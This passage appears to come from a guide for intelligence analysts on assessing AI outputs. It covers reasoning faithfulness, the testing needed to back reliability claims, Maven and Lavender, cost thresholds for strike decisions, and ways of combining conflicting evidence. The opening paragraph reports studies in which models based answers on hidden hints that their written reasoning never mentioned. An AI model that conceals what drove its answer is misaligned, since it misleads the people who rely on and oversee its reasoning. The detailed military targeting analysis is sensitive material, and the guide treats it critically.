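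To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer, researchers often add a misleading hint to the request. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews two studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which models frequently based their answers on such hints without mentioning them. In intelligence work, the hint might be a previous shift's label of "probable headquarters" on a building, or a request to "confirm" that the building is one. The same paper cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, but that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The evidence on larger models conflicts. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes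 them as generally more faithful in earlier tests, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports evidence that they were less so.

Faithful reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between its overall measures of faithfulness and whether answers were correct. An analyst should therefore not rate an assessment as more likely to be right just because its reasoning reads well.

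An analyst can test a model's stated reasoning with a method described in *Position* (2026). She changes a factor that the reasoning treats as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as it should. If the model writes that an antenna shows that a building is a headquarters, she can delete the antenna from the description and ask again. If the model still concludes that the building is a headquarters, the antenna was not decisive.

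### How much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose a vendor claims that its system errs in fewer than 1 percent of cases. A test on 300 representative cases with no errors supports that claim at 95 percent confidence. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent, and it would be even lower if the error rate were higher.

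When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases closely approximates the upper limit on the error rate. Thirty cases without an error support a rate below about 10 percent, and 3,000 support one below about 0.1 percent. A single error in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. A tester who expected one error would need about 475 cases to support a claim that the rate is below 1 percent.

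The test cases must resemble the ones the system will face and be independent of each other. Three hundred frames from one drone flight over one base may be little better than a single case. The developers must not have used the test cases to improve the system. If they fix each failure and rerun the same 300 cases, an eventual perfect score is very little evidence of how the system will perform on new ones.

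The test also has to include enough cases where the error being measured could occur. In the invented region with 100 launchers among 10,000 sites, a random sample of 300 sites would contain about three launchers. A perfect result would be good evidence that the detector rarely flags sites without launchers, but almost no evidence that it rarely misses launchers. Testers need a large sample of sites known to have launchers to measure how often the detector misses them, and a sample of flags to measure how often a flag is right.

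### When conditions change

A test result applies only to the kinds of cases in the sample. It no longer holds when the terrain, season, sensor, enemy tactics or model version changes. The system may still attach the same confidence scores to its claims, so the analyst may get no warning.

Maven's accuracy can fall sharply with changes in terrain or weather. In tests reported in 2024, it correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can drop below 30 percent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. According to the online reference *The world this wiki*, models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent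 rate in the Philippines, where people walked against a background of jungle instead of dust.

A poor performance figure can also go out of date. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview, discusses the early weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Maven's algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. The US military gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, after which the algorithms began to find targets. The 2024 figures describe past performance, so an analyst should not use them to estimate how well Maven performs now.

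"Accuracy" may also mean different things in different reports. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy rate of about 80 percent one week into the first combat trials, which began in December 2017. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The reports may describe different places, but both could be true of the same place. If vehicles were rare, an algorithm could correctly label 80 percent of those in view and still produce more false detections than correct ones. Before using an accuracy figure, an analyst needs to know whether it measures the share of real objects the algorithm identified or the share of its detections that were correct.

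A correct detection may still leave the most important question unanswered. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven was right that there was a vehicle, but its accuracy at recognising vehicles is no evidence that the people inside were fighters.

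Newer official figures mostly concern speed and volume. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over much of Maven, and the Ukrainian news outlet Hvylya reports that by November 2025 the agency's computer-vision models were detecting objects nearly five times faster than before, and that detections numbered in the billions. Manson told Bateman that algorithms developed to recognise Chinese destroyers had sometimes succeeded, but gave no success rate. No newer overall accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public.

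The US military may not have kept the records needed to calculate how often machine-generated assessments used in strikes were right. Airwars asked about a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A US official had said that Maven helped identify targets for that night's strikes, but a military spokesperson told Airwars that there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of them. If nobody records which strikes used AI, their results can't be compared with those of other strikes. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. This is only weak evidence that it hadn't, because, as Shabibi notes, the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used its algorithms is classified.

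An analyst with the right clearance may be able to see internal test results. She should ask for results for the same type of object, terrain, sensor and model version as the assessment she is judging. If there are none, she should treat the system as untested for her purpose and base her estimate on evidence she can check herself.

### How people respond to a calibrated probability

A well-calibrated number helps only if people act on it. Nizri and colleagues tested whether they do in two experiments with American crowd workers. In the first, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans. For each loan, they then saw the system's estimate of the chance of repayment and could change their rating. They earned small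 bonuses for good decisions and lost money for bad ones. After every case, participants in both experiments learned the real outcome and rated their trust in the system.

The researchers divided the participants among five versions of the system. The first showed the model's original probabilities, and the second showed calibrated ones. The third and fourth adjusted the original and calibrated probabilities, respectively, using prospect theory, which holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. With the study's settings, people would treat 90 percent as about 79 percent, so the system showed a higher number to compensate. The fifth version showed numbers similar to those in the fourth but paired them with random outcomes.

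Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the system's predictions. When the researchers added the prospect-theory adjustment to calibrated probabilities, decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely than with any other version, except that in the loan experiment the difference from the version with adjusted but uncalibrated probabilities was not significant. Reported trust did not differ significantly among the four versions with real outcomes, so asking people whether they trust a system may not reveal how they use it.

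The participants were not experts and had little at stake, so analysts and commanders may behave differently. The study measured whether people followed the predictions, not whether they decided well. Nizri and colleagues cite earlier work by Vodrahalli and others in which showing people exaggerated confidence did make their final decisions more accurate.

An intelligence agency would still have good reason not to adjust the numbers it shows. If a system displayed 90 percent for a claim with a 79 percent chance of being true, an analyst following Directive 203 would write "very likely" instead of "likely". Another analyst might later combine the inflated figure with new evidence, which would carry the error into her estimate. The agency could instead show the calibrated probability and the record behind it, such as "150 of 200 similar claims proved true". However, Nizri and colleagues did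 not test whether people follow a number more closely when they see it in that form.

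## Setting the thresholds for accepting, questioning and blocking

Whether a 70 percent likelihood is enough to act on depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Under a simple rule from decision theory, the analyst estimates the average loss from accepting, from questioning and from blocking the assessment, then chooses the option with the smallest loss.

### Comparing the three costs

The rule uses four numbers. The first, p, is the probability that the assessment is right. F is the loss from using a false assessment, M is the loss from blocking a true one, and k is the loss from making a check, such as an hour of a colleague's time.

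| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − p) × F |
| Block | p × M |
| Question, if the check is perfect | k |

The proposed strike on the two-storey building can serve as an example, with invented losses of F = 100, M = 10 and k = 1 in arbitrary units. If the building is 60 percent likely to be a headquarters, the average loss is 40 from accepting, 6 from blocking and 1 from questioning, so the analyst should question the assessment.

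Accepting has a lower expected loss than checking only when (1 − p) × 100 is below 1, so p must be above 0.99. Blocking has a lower expected loss than checking only when p × 10 is below 1, so p must be below 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.99, the analyst should question the assessment. For other losses, the thresholds with a perfect check are 1 − k/F for accepting and k/M for blocking, where k is the loss from checking, F the loss from accepting a false assessment, and M the loss from blocking a true one.

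When no check is possible before the decision, accepting and blocking have the same expected loss at p = F/(F + M), which is 100/110, or about 0.91. Below that threshold, blocking has the lower expected loss, so an analyst who has no time to check a strike nomination with p = 0.85 should block it.

### Checks that make mistakes

Suppose the colleague who does the check wrongly passes 20 percent of false assessments and wrongly rejects 5 percent of true ones. The analyst uses whatever passes and blocks the rest. Questioning now costs:

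k + (1 − p) × 0.20 × F + p × 0.05 × M = 21 − 19.5p

The expected loss from checking equals the expected loss from accepting at p = 79/80.5, or about 0.98, and the expected loss from blocking at p = 21/29.5, or about 0.71. The range in which checking is the best option has therefore narrowed from 0.10–0.99 to 0.71–0.98.

It shrinks because a check is worth doing only if the result could change what the analyst does. An assessment that starts at 50 percent and passes this check is about 83 percent likely to be true. That is still below the 91 percent threshold, so she should block it whether it passes or fails, and the hour is wasted. An assessment that starts at 99.5 percent and fails the check is still about 93 percent likely to be true, so she would accept it either way.

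The headquarters assessment, at 60 percent, now falls below the blocking threshold, since the expected loss is 9.3 from questioning it and 6 from blocking it. A second check may make questioning the better choice. If another colleague with the same error rates independently checks whatever the first one passes, only 4 percent of false assessments get through both, and the expected loss from questioning drops to about 3.8, including the extra check. But if both colleagues rely on the same 2019 land record, the second check adds very little.

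An analyst should never order a check that costs more than it can save. A check saves the most when accepting and blocking cost the same. Before subtracting its own cost, it then saves (1 − the sum of the two error rates) × FM/(F + M). With these invented costs, that is 9.1 for a perfect check and 6.8 for the weaker one.

### Warnings of attack

Ignoring a true warning is usually a worse mistake than acting on a false one. Suppose a system forecasts that a neighbouring army will attack within the week, and accepting the forecast means putting troops on alert. Suppose also that a false alarm does 10 units of harm and a missed attack does 100, the reverse of the invented figures for the strike.

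| | Strike (F = 100, M = 10) | Warning (F = 10, M = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | Block below 0.10, accept above 0.99 | Block below 0.01, accept above 0.90 |
| Weaker check | Block below 0.71, accept above 0.98 | Block below 0.03, accept above 0.54 |
| No check possible | Accept above 0.91, otherwise block | Accept above 0.09, otherwise block |

These warning thresholds apply only to raising the alert. If a commander wanted to use the same forecast to justify striking first, F would be far higher than 10, because a false forecast could start a war. F also rises if the neighbour might mistake the alert for preparations to attack.

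The analyst needs a reviewer who rarely passes false assessments when she is deciding whether to strike, and one who rarely rejects true assessments when she is deciding whether to dismiss a warning. If the reviewer passed 5 percent of false warnings but rejected 20 percent of true ones, she should send a warning up without waiting for the review once the probability that it was true reached 0.29.

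A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, reports that an experienced analyst found Hamas's plans for breaking through Israel's border but could not get a meeting with her intelligence unit's top commanders before the attack of 7 October 2023. Two former senior officers blamed the unit's emphasis on technology, which they said had weakened a tradition of junior analysts briefing commanders directly. The warning came from a person, but missing a machine's warning in the same way would be no less harmful. The account does not include how many false warnings reached those commanders, so we cannot judge from it whether their threshold was too high.

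Accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one can both be grave mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. Had the output been wrong, accepting it might have left the ship open to attack. If F and M are both 100 and no check is possible, the threshold between accepting and blocking is 0.50. If a perfect check is available and carries a loss of 1, an analyst should question any assessment with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99.

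### The cost of waiting

A check also takes time, and the delay does the most harm when the assessment is true. Suppose the check on the headquarters takes six hours and there is a 30 percent chance that a real headquarters will move in that time. Waiting adds 0.3 × 10 × p to the expected loss from even a perfect check. The acceptance threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.96, and the blocking threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.14. However long the check takes, the acceptance threshold cannot fall below 0.91, because below that point blocking has a lower expected loss than accepting.

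Delay has a much larger effect on warnings. If there is a 30 percent chance that a real attack will begin before the check is finished, waiting adds 30p to the expected loss from checking, and the acceptance threshold falls from 0.90 to about 0.23. A commander can reduce this loss by taking a minor, reversible precaution during the check. If cancelling leave adds 2 to the expected loss but cuts the loss from a surprise attack during the check from 100 to 20, the acceptance threshold rises to about 0.44, so the analyst can check warnings over a wider range of probabilities before the full alert.

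### Chow's rule and its successors

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out an early version of this rule for machines that read printed characters, in papers from 1957 and 1970. His machine could refer a smudged letter to a person, which engineers call the reject option. If every error carries the same loss, and every referral carries the same smaller loss, the machine should refer a letter whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below a fixed threshold. For a yes-or-no claim, this is the perfect-check rule with F equal to M. If F and M are both 10 and the loss from a referral is 1, the machine refers any claim with a probability between 0.10 and 0.90.

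Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty, however well the person who takes over reads the letter. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to hand over a case from the accuracy and biases of the person who will receive it. Suppose a colleague wrongly passes 5 percent of false claims about vehicles but 40 percent of false claims about what a building is for, and rejects 5 percent of true claims of either kind. With the strike costs, the blocking threshold is 41 percent for vehicles and 83 percent for buildings, so an analyst should send him a vehicle claim that is 60 percent likely to be true but block a building claim with the same probability. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that learning to defer assumes the person's performance doesn't change.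 Analysts get better with practice and worse when tired, so an agency would have to keep measuring their error rates.

Henrique and Santos propose a method that learns from each result when to rely on a person and when on an AI. It uses a "contextual bandit", an algorithm that learns by trial and error which choices work best in different situations. The algorithm receives the facts of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and their joint decision. It estimates which answer would earn the highest reward, then marks each opinion as one to trust or not.

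In a replay of decisions from three earlier experiments, on second dates, the risk that released defendants would break their terms, and bowel lesions, the method raised rewards by 10 to 38 percent. In the bowel data, which covered 8,619 diagnoses, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost a point. Doctors using the AI scored 5,979, the AI alone scored 6,303, and the best version of the method scored about 7,858. Another version scored 4,380, which was worse than the doctors without AI. The best version differed between experiments, so an agency would have to test several on its own records.

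The method would be hard to use in intelligence work. Henrique and Santos assume immediate, accurate feedback, which intelligence agencies seldom get, and they have not tried the method in live decisions. Giving equal points to every kind of mistake also would not suit a strike, where F and M are far apart, so the agency would still have to set F and M itself.

### Lavender

Reports about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has used in Gaza, describe thresholds applied to people. The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender compares people with known militants and rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants. In a 2023 lecture, an Israeli intelligence commander described such a system and said his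 staff rank the results and set a threshold.

The officers told +972 that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the system. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, which took one officer about 20 seconds. That check would miss every man Lavender wrongly selected. On days without enough targets, the same officer said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

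The IDF, Israel's military, rejects this account. Its statement in The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, denies using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and says analysts must verify each target independently. The dispute revived in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that draws on 24 military or intelligence whistleblowers, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). The IDF replied that nobody can verify who the anonymous witnesses are and that only people select and approve strikes. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF later denied that its directives had ever automatically authorised strikes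 that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

The Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald supports parts of +972's account and complicates others. Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender scores how likely a person is to be a militant, which contradicts the army's denial. Before the war, the rules required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. The army cut this to one when the war began, and one soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked with none. But vetting targets from Lavender and the Gospel, a related system, took between three minutes and five hours.

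Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's reporting when they call the early accounts of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They think strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. The vetting times reported by the Post contradict a uniform 20 seconds, but one of its sources also said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Practice probably varied between units and over time. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* adds that +972's own sources described a separate check on expected civilian harm before bombing, so the 20 seconds did not cover the whole decision.

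If the reported 90 percent is accurate, accepting without a further check is better than blocking under the cost rule only if F is less than nine times M, meaning that attacking a wrongly identified man is less than nine times as bad as leaving a real junior militant alone. If a reliable check was available, skipping it made sense only if the burden of checking outweighed a tenth of F. One of +972's sources defended the practice on roughly these grounds, arguing that junior militants did not justify the manpower and time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a London defence institute, recommends corroborating a model's identification with other intelligence unless its certainty is near 100 percent, and preferably even then.

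An average accuracy of 90 percent can also hide groups with much lower accuracy. In an invented example, a system flags 1,000 people, and 90 percent of them are militants. The share is 98 percent among the 500 people with the highest scores, 88 percent among the next 300 and 73 percent among the last 200. Lowering the threshold adds people who are probably even less likely to be militants, and the original sample contains no evidence about them. A shortage of targets is a poor reason to lower the threshold, because it doesn't make a mistaken strike less harmful or a junior militant more dangerous.

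The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is not the same as being a fighter. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers told +972 that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. An analyst has to check that p refers to the claim the strike depends on.

A strike on a correctly identified militant may still kill his family, but the rule so far includes no harm from accepting a true assessment. If commanders expect the same harm to bystanders, C, whether or not the assessment is right, accepting is better than blocking only when the probability that the assessment is true is above (F + C)/(F + M). With the invented strike figures, setting C at 5 raises this threshold from 0.91 to 0.95. If C exceeds 10, the value of M, blocking is better even when the assessment is certain to be true.

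Estimates of C can be poor too. A soldier told the Post that his unit estimated how many people remained in about 50 buildings by comparing the number of phones near a cell tower with the area's usual population. At 25 percent occupancy or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could be sent to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

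### Putting numbers on lives

The rule needs only the ratios between F, M, C and k, since multiplying all four by the same number leaves every threshold unchanged. It can therefore be used without putting a price on a life, which many people will say is impossible. Anyone who sets a threshold for strikes has already chosen a ratio, at least implicitly, and writing it down lets others dispute it.

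The objection still has force, because a ratio implies that a large enough military gain can justify any risk of killing the wrong person. Someone who thinks that killing on doubtful evidence is wrong whatever the gain will not accept this. A commander who shares that view can set a minimum probability for strikes on people and keep it however large M is. The law sets further limits that apply whatever the calculation shows. The side that chooses F also has a conflict of interest, because it does not suffer the mistaken strikes and may set F too low.

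Another problem is the number of decisions. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that when an army produces targets by the thousand, examining attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about the overall result. Similarly, a threshold that seems strict for one target can allow many errors across thousands. If each of the 13,000 targets that Maven helped US forces strike in Iran had been 99 percent likely to be right, about 130 would still have been wrong.

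If the hundredth mistaken strike does more damage than the first, perhaps because it turns an ally against the war, F rises during the campaign and the acceptance threshold should rise with it. A commander could instead limit the expected number of mistakes across the campaign and calculate the required probability from that limit. A limit of 26 mistakes in 13,000 strikes would require an average probability of 99.8 percent that a strike is not a mistake.

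### When the costs are guesses

F, M and k are always rough estimates. The analyst can test how much this matters by changing one cost at a time and recalculating the thresholds. This table does so for the invented strike:

| Costs | Perfect check: block below / accept above | Weaker check: block below / accept above |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.98 |
| F halved to 50 | 0.10 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.96 |
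| F doubled to 200 | 0.10 / 0.995 | 0.83 / 0.99 |
| M halved to 5 | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.85 / 0.98 |
| M doubled to 20 | 0.05 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.98 |
| k doubled to 2 | 0.20 / 0.98 | 0.75 / 0.97 |

The acceptance threshold barely changes. Two officers whose estimates of any one cost differed by a factor of two would still agree that 90 percent is too low to accept a strike nomination without a check. The blocking threshold varies much more, from 0.54 to 0.85 with the weaker check. With a perfect check it never exceeds 0.20, so an agency unsure of its costs may gain more from improving its checks than from refining its cost estimates.

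Larger errors do matter. If F were 10 instead of 100, the acceptance threshold with the weaker check would fall to 0.82, and if F were 1,000 it would rise to 0.998. So the officers need to agree at least on whether a mistaken strike is about as bad as a missed one, ten times worse or a hundred times worse.

Raising the acceptance threshold slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99, cuts the permitted error rate from four in 100 assessments to one in 100. An analyst can seldom estimate p closely enough to tell 0.96 from 0.99. Unless a system has handled about 300 representative cases without an error, she should question or block its strike nominations. When she accepts one, she should give the commander the estimated probability as well as the verbal label, because "almost certain" covers both 0.96 and 0.99.

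## Resolving conflicting signals

All these thresholds depend on p, the probability that the assessment is right, but an analyst often has conflicting evidence. For instance, a database may list a compound as a barracks while a colleague is sure it is a school. Before estimating p, the analyst should work out what kind of conflict it is, because many can be resolved by opening a file or comparing two dates.

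### Five kinds of conflict

| Conflict | First step |
|---|---|
| The assessment and its own sources | Open the source and correct the assessment to match it |
| Two models | Compare the evidence each model received |
| One model on repeated runs | Find the claim on which the runs differ and trace it |
| The machine and a human colleague | Ask the colleague what he observed, and when |
| New information and old | Compare the dates of observation and ask whether the thing could have changed in between |

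If a summary mentions three launchers and the field report mentions three vehicles, the analyst can read the report to confirm what it contains. She then has to recheck every conclusion that relied on the launchers. Reading the report does not establish whether the report itself is right.

Two models may disagree because one searched an archive that ends in March and the other also had an image from May. Giving both models the same evidence will show whether that difference caused the disagreement. If they still disagree, the analyst has to examine the evidence herself. Choosing the model with the better general record is a poor substitute, since that record may be based on other kinds of questions.

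When a model contradicts itself, running it ten more times and taking the most common answer may add little, as Ding's results showed. Finding where the runs diverge is more useful because it shows the analyst which claim to trace.

A colleague who disagrees with the machine may know something it never received, such as the contents of a phone call from an embassy, or he may have read the same database entry the machine used. The analyst should ask for his view before telling him the machine's conclusion, so it doesn't influence his answer.

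Newer information does not always deserve more weight, since a fresh rumour may be worth less than an old survey. How quickly evidence goes out of date depends on the subject. A tank can move within the hour, but a building usually keeps its use for years. Two conflicting reports may also both be right, for example if a compound was a barracks in 2019 and has since become a school.

### Combining evidence that disagrees

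If the conflict remains, the analyst can use likelihood ratios to weigh the two sides. In an invented case, a database entry makes a compound 90 percent likely to be military, which is odds of 9 to 1. The analyst then finds a note that the compound is now a school, the kind of note that also figures in the Minab case. She judges that such a note is 20 times more probable if the compound is a school than if it is military. Because the note counts against the military claim, she divides the odds by 20:

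odds that the site is military = 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45

probability = 0.45 ÷ 1.45 = 31%

The database entry still raises the probability of the military claim. If she had started from even odds, the note would have reduced it to just under 5 percent.

The analyst's ratio of 20 is a judgment. She might reach it by estimating that 40 in 100 schools on former military sites would have prompted such a note, and that 2 in 100 working barracks would have one by mistake. If she is unsure, she can try a range of ratios. A ratio of 5 gives the military claim a probability of 64 percent, and a ratio of 50 gives it 15 percent. The probability is therefore uncertain, but no ratio in that range supports a strike.

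The calculation also assumes that the compound is either military or a school. A barracks and a school could share it, which would fit both the entry and the note. The analyst should treat this as a third possibility, because a strike could then kill children even though the label "military" was correct.

### Counting one source several times

Suppose the analyst starts from even odds and has three reports that the compound is military, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If three people observed the compound independently, she multiplies the ratios and gets odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98 percent. If all three reports repeat one person's observation, she counts the ratio only once and gets odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If she treated the copies as independent, she would put the chance of error below 2 percent when it was 20 percent.

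Reports can also be partly independent. The general rule is to multiply the odds by each report's ratio given the earlier reports. A pure copy has a ratio of 1, because it would exist whether the original was right or wrong. A second person who interprets the same photograph may catch a misreading but will not discover that the photograph is old. His report might have a ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, so the two reports together would give odds of 6 to 1, or 86 percent.

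An analyst who cannot tell where the reports came from should calculate the result both ways. If the decision is whether to strike, she should use the lower figure.

### Why votes and averages can mislead

In another invented case, four models use the same database entry, and each outputs a 90 percent chance that a compound is military. A colleague has a new image of children in a playground there. The analyst thinks such an image is 50 times as likely at a school as at a barracks. Starting from even odds, the image alone would lower the chance that the compound is military to about 2 percent.

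A majority vote favors "military" by four to one, and the five estimates average 72 percent. But the four models rely on the same piece of evidence, which has a likelihood ratio of 9. Counting that evidence once and combining it with the image gives odds of 9 to 50 for "military", or a probability of 15 percent. The vote and the average both obscure the colleague's observation because they weight every source equally, regardless of how much its evidence rules out.

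A single observation should not always override the models. If the four models had relied on four independent observations, each with a ratio of 9, the odds would be 6,561 to 50, a probability of about 99 percent, and she should suspect that the colleague had opened an image of the wrong place. An observation's error rate also limits its ratio. If colleagues mistakenly report a playground at one barracks in 50, the ratio for such a report cannot exceed 50.

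Averaging works better when several people judge the same evidence separately, because some of their random errors cancel out. Weighting each person's contribution may improve accuracy more than a plain average does, as it did in earlier work cited in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018).

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long taught analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method of looking for evidence that refutes a claim. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. She prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.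 She then checks which evidence the ranking depends on and what new observation would change it.

For an invented compound, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Barracks | Warehouse | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry: military | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Trucks in the yard | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Colleague's note: school | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
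| Playground in a new image | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The trucks fit every explanation, so they do not help her choose between them. An analyst who considered only the barracks might have counted them as support. One piece of evidence counts against the school, two against the barracks and three against the warehouse. This ranking depends on the note and the image, so she should check that they do not come from the same person.

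The experimental evidence for ACH is discouraging. Mandel and colleagues gave a probability task to two groups of intelligence analysts from the same cohort. One group had just learned ACH and used it on the task, while the other was untrained. The ACH group was better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but its probability estimates broke the rules of probability more often and were marginally less accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

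Part of the problem is the method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019) that its results depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the odds calculation, when some explanations start out far more probable than others. If the database entry had made the compound 99.9 percent likely to be military, a note with a ratio of 20 would lower that only to 98 percent, but the marks in the table would be the same as at 90 percent. The marks also give weak and strong clues the same weight. A 2009 US government primer and a 2013 British defence handbook both include the method, and Dhami and colleagues find its popularity surprising given how little it has been tested.

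The table can still help an analyst to think of alternatives, as Directive 203 requires. She should use likelihood ratios for the probabilities.

### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when its computers reported an American missile launch. Four more reports followed. The bunker's staff had to validate such warnings before they went to the main command centre. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false.

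Forden, Podvig and Postol (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000) think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the sensors of a single satellite, imitating the glow of missile exhaust. If their reconstruction is correct, all five launch warnings had the same cause, so the last four did little to confirm the first.

Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve many missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service that year, and the ground-based radars showed nothing. Radar was the best available check because clouds and sunlight could not have caused the same error in it. But Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes later. Until then, the screens would have been empty whether or not the attack was real, so they were almost no evidence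 of a false alarm.

An example with invented figures shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose the odds of an attack in that hour were 1 to 100,000, and an alarm was 1,000 times as likely during an attack as without one. After the alarm, the odds would be 1 to 100. If a report of only five missiles was ten times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, the odds would then be 1 to 1,000.

Counting the missiles relied on a belief about how the United States would start a war, and it would not help with a false alarm that showed a massive attack. In 1979, computer errors at several US military headquarters produced a warning of 2,200 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Radar and satellite reports showed that the warning was false. Checking with a separate sensor is therefore a better general rule than counting the missiles.

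Petrov described his decision as partly an educated guess, according to Russia Matters. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017), said Petrov's protocols required him to report the launches up the chain of command. Accounts differ on what his superiors knew. According to NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, he decided not to report the alert. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov recalled its officers calling him for more information.

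The next year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite in a different orbit. At least one satellite would then always have a view of the missile fields without reflections, so later officers could check an alarm against a second observation.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civilian traffic. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

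The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a Mode III transponder code, which any aircraft can send. But the crew told the captain, William Rogers, that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

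The F-14 label had come from another instrument. An operator saw a military code, Mode II, on its readout and linked it to the airliner. He had probably left the readout set to the area around the airfield, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew therefore had two conflicting machine signals, and a rule to trust the machine would not have helped them choose between the two.

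The false report that the aircraft was descending came mainly from one operator, who repeated it although his own display must have shown a climb. Three others supported him, but Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the investigation as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. Medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the operator was convinced the aircraft was a fighter, he may have unconsciously distorted data that did not fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without taking the few seconds needed to look at the display in front of him.

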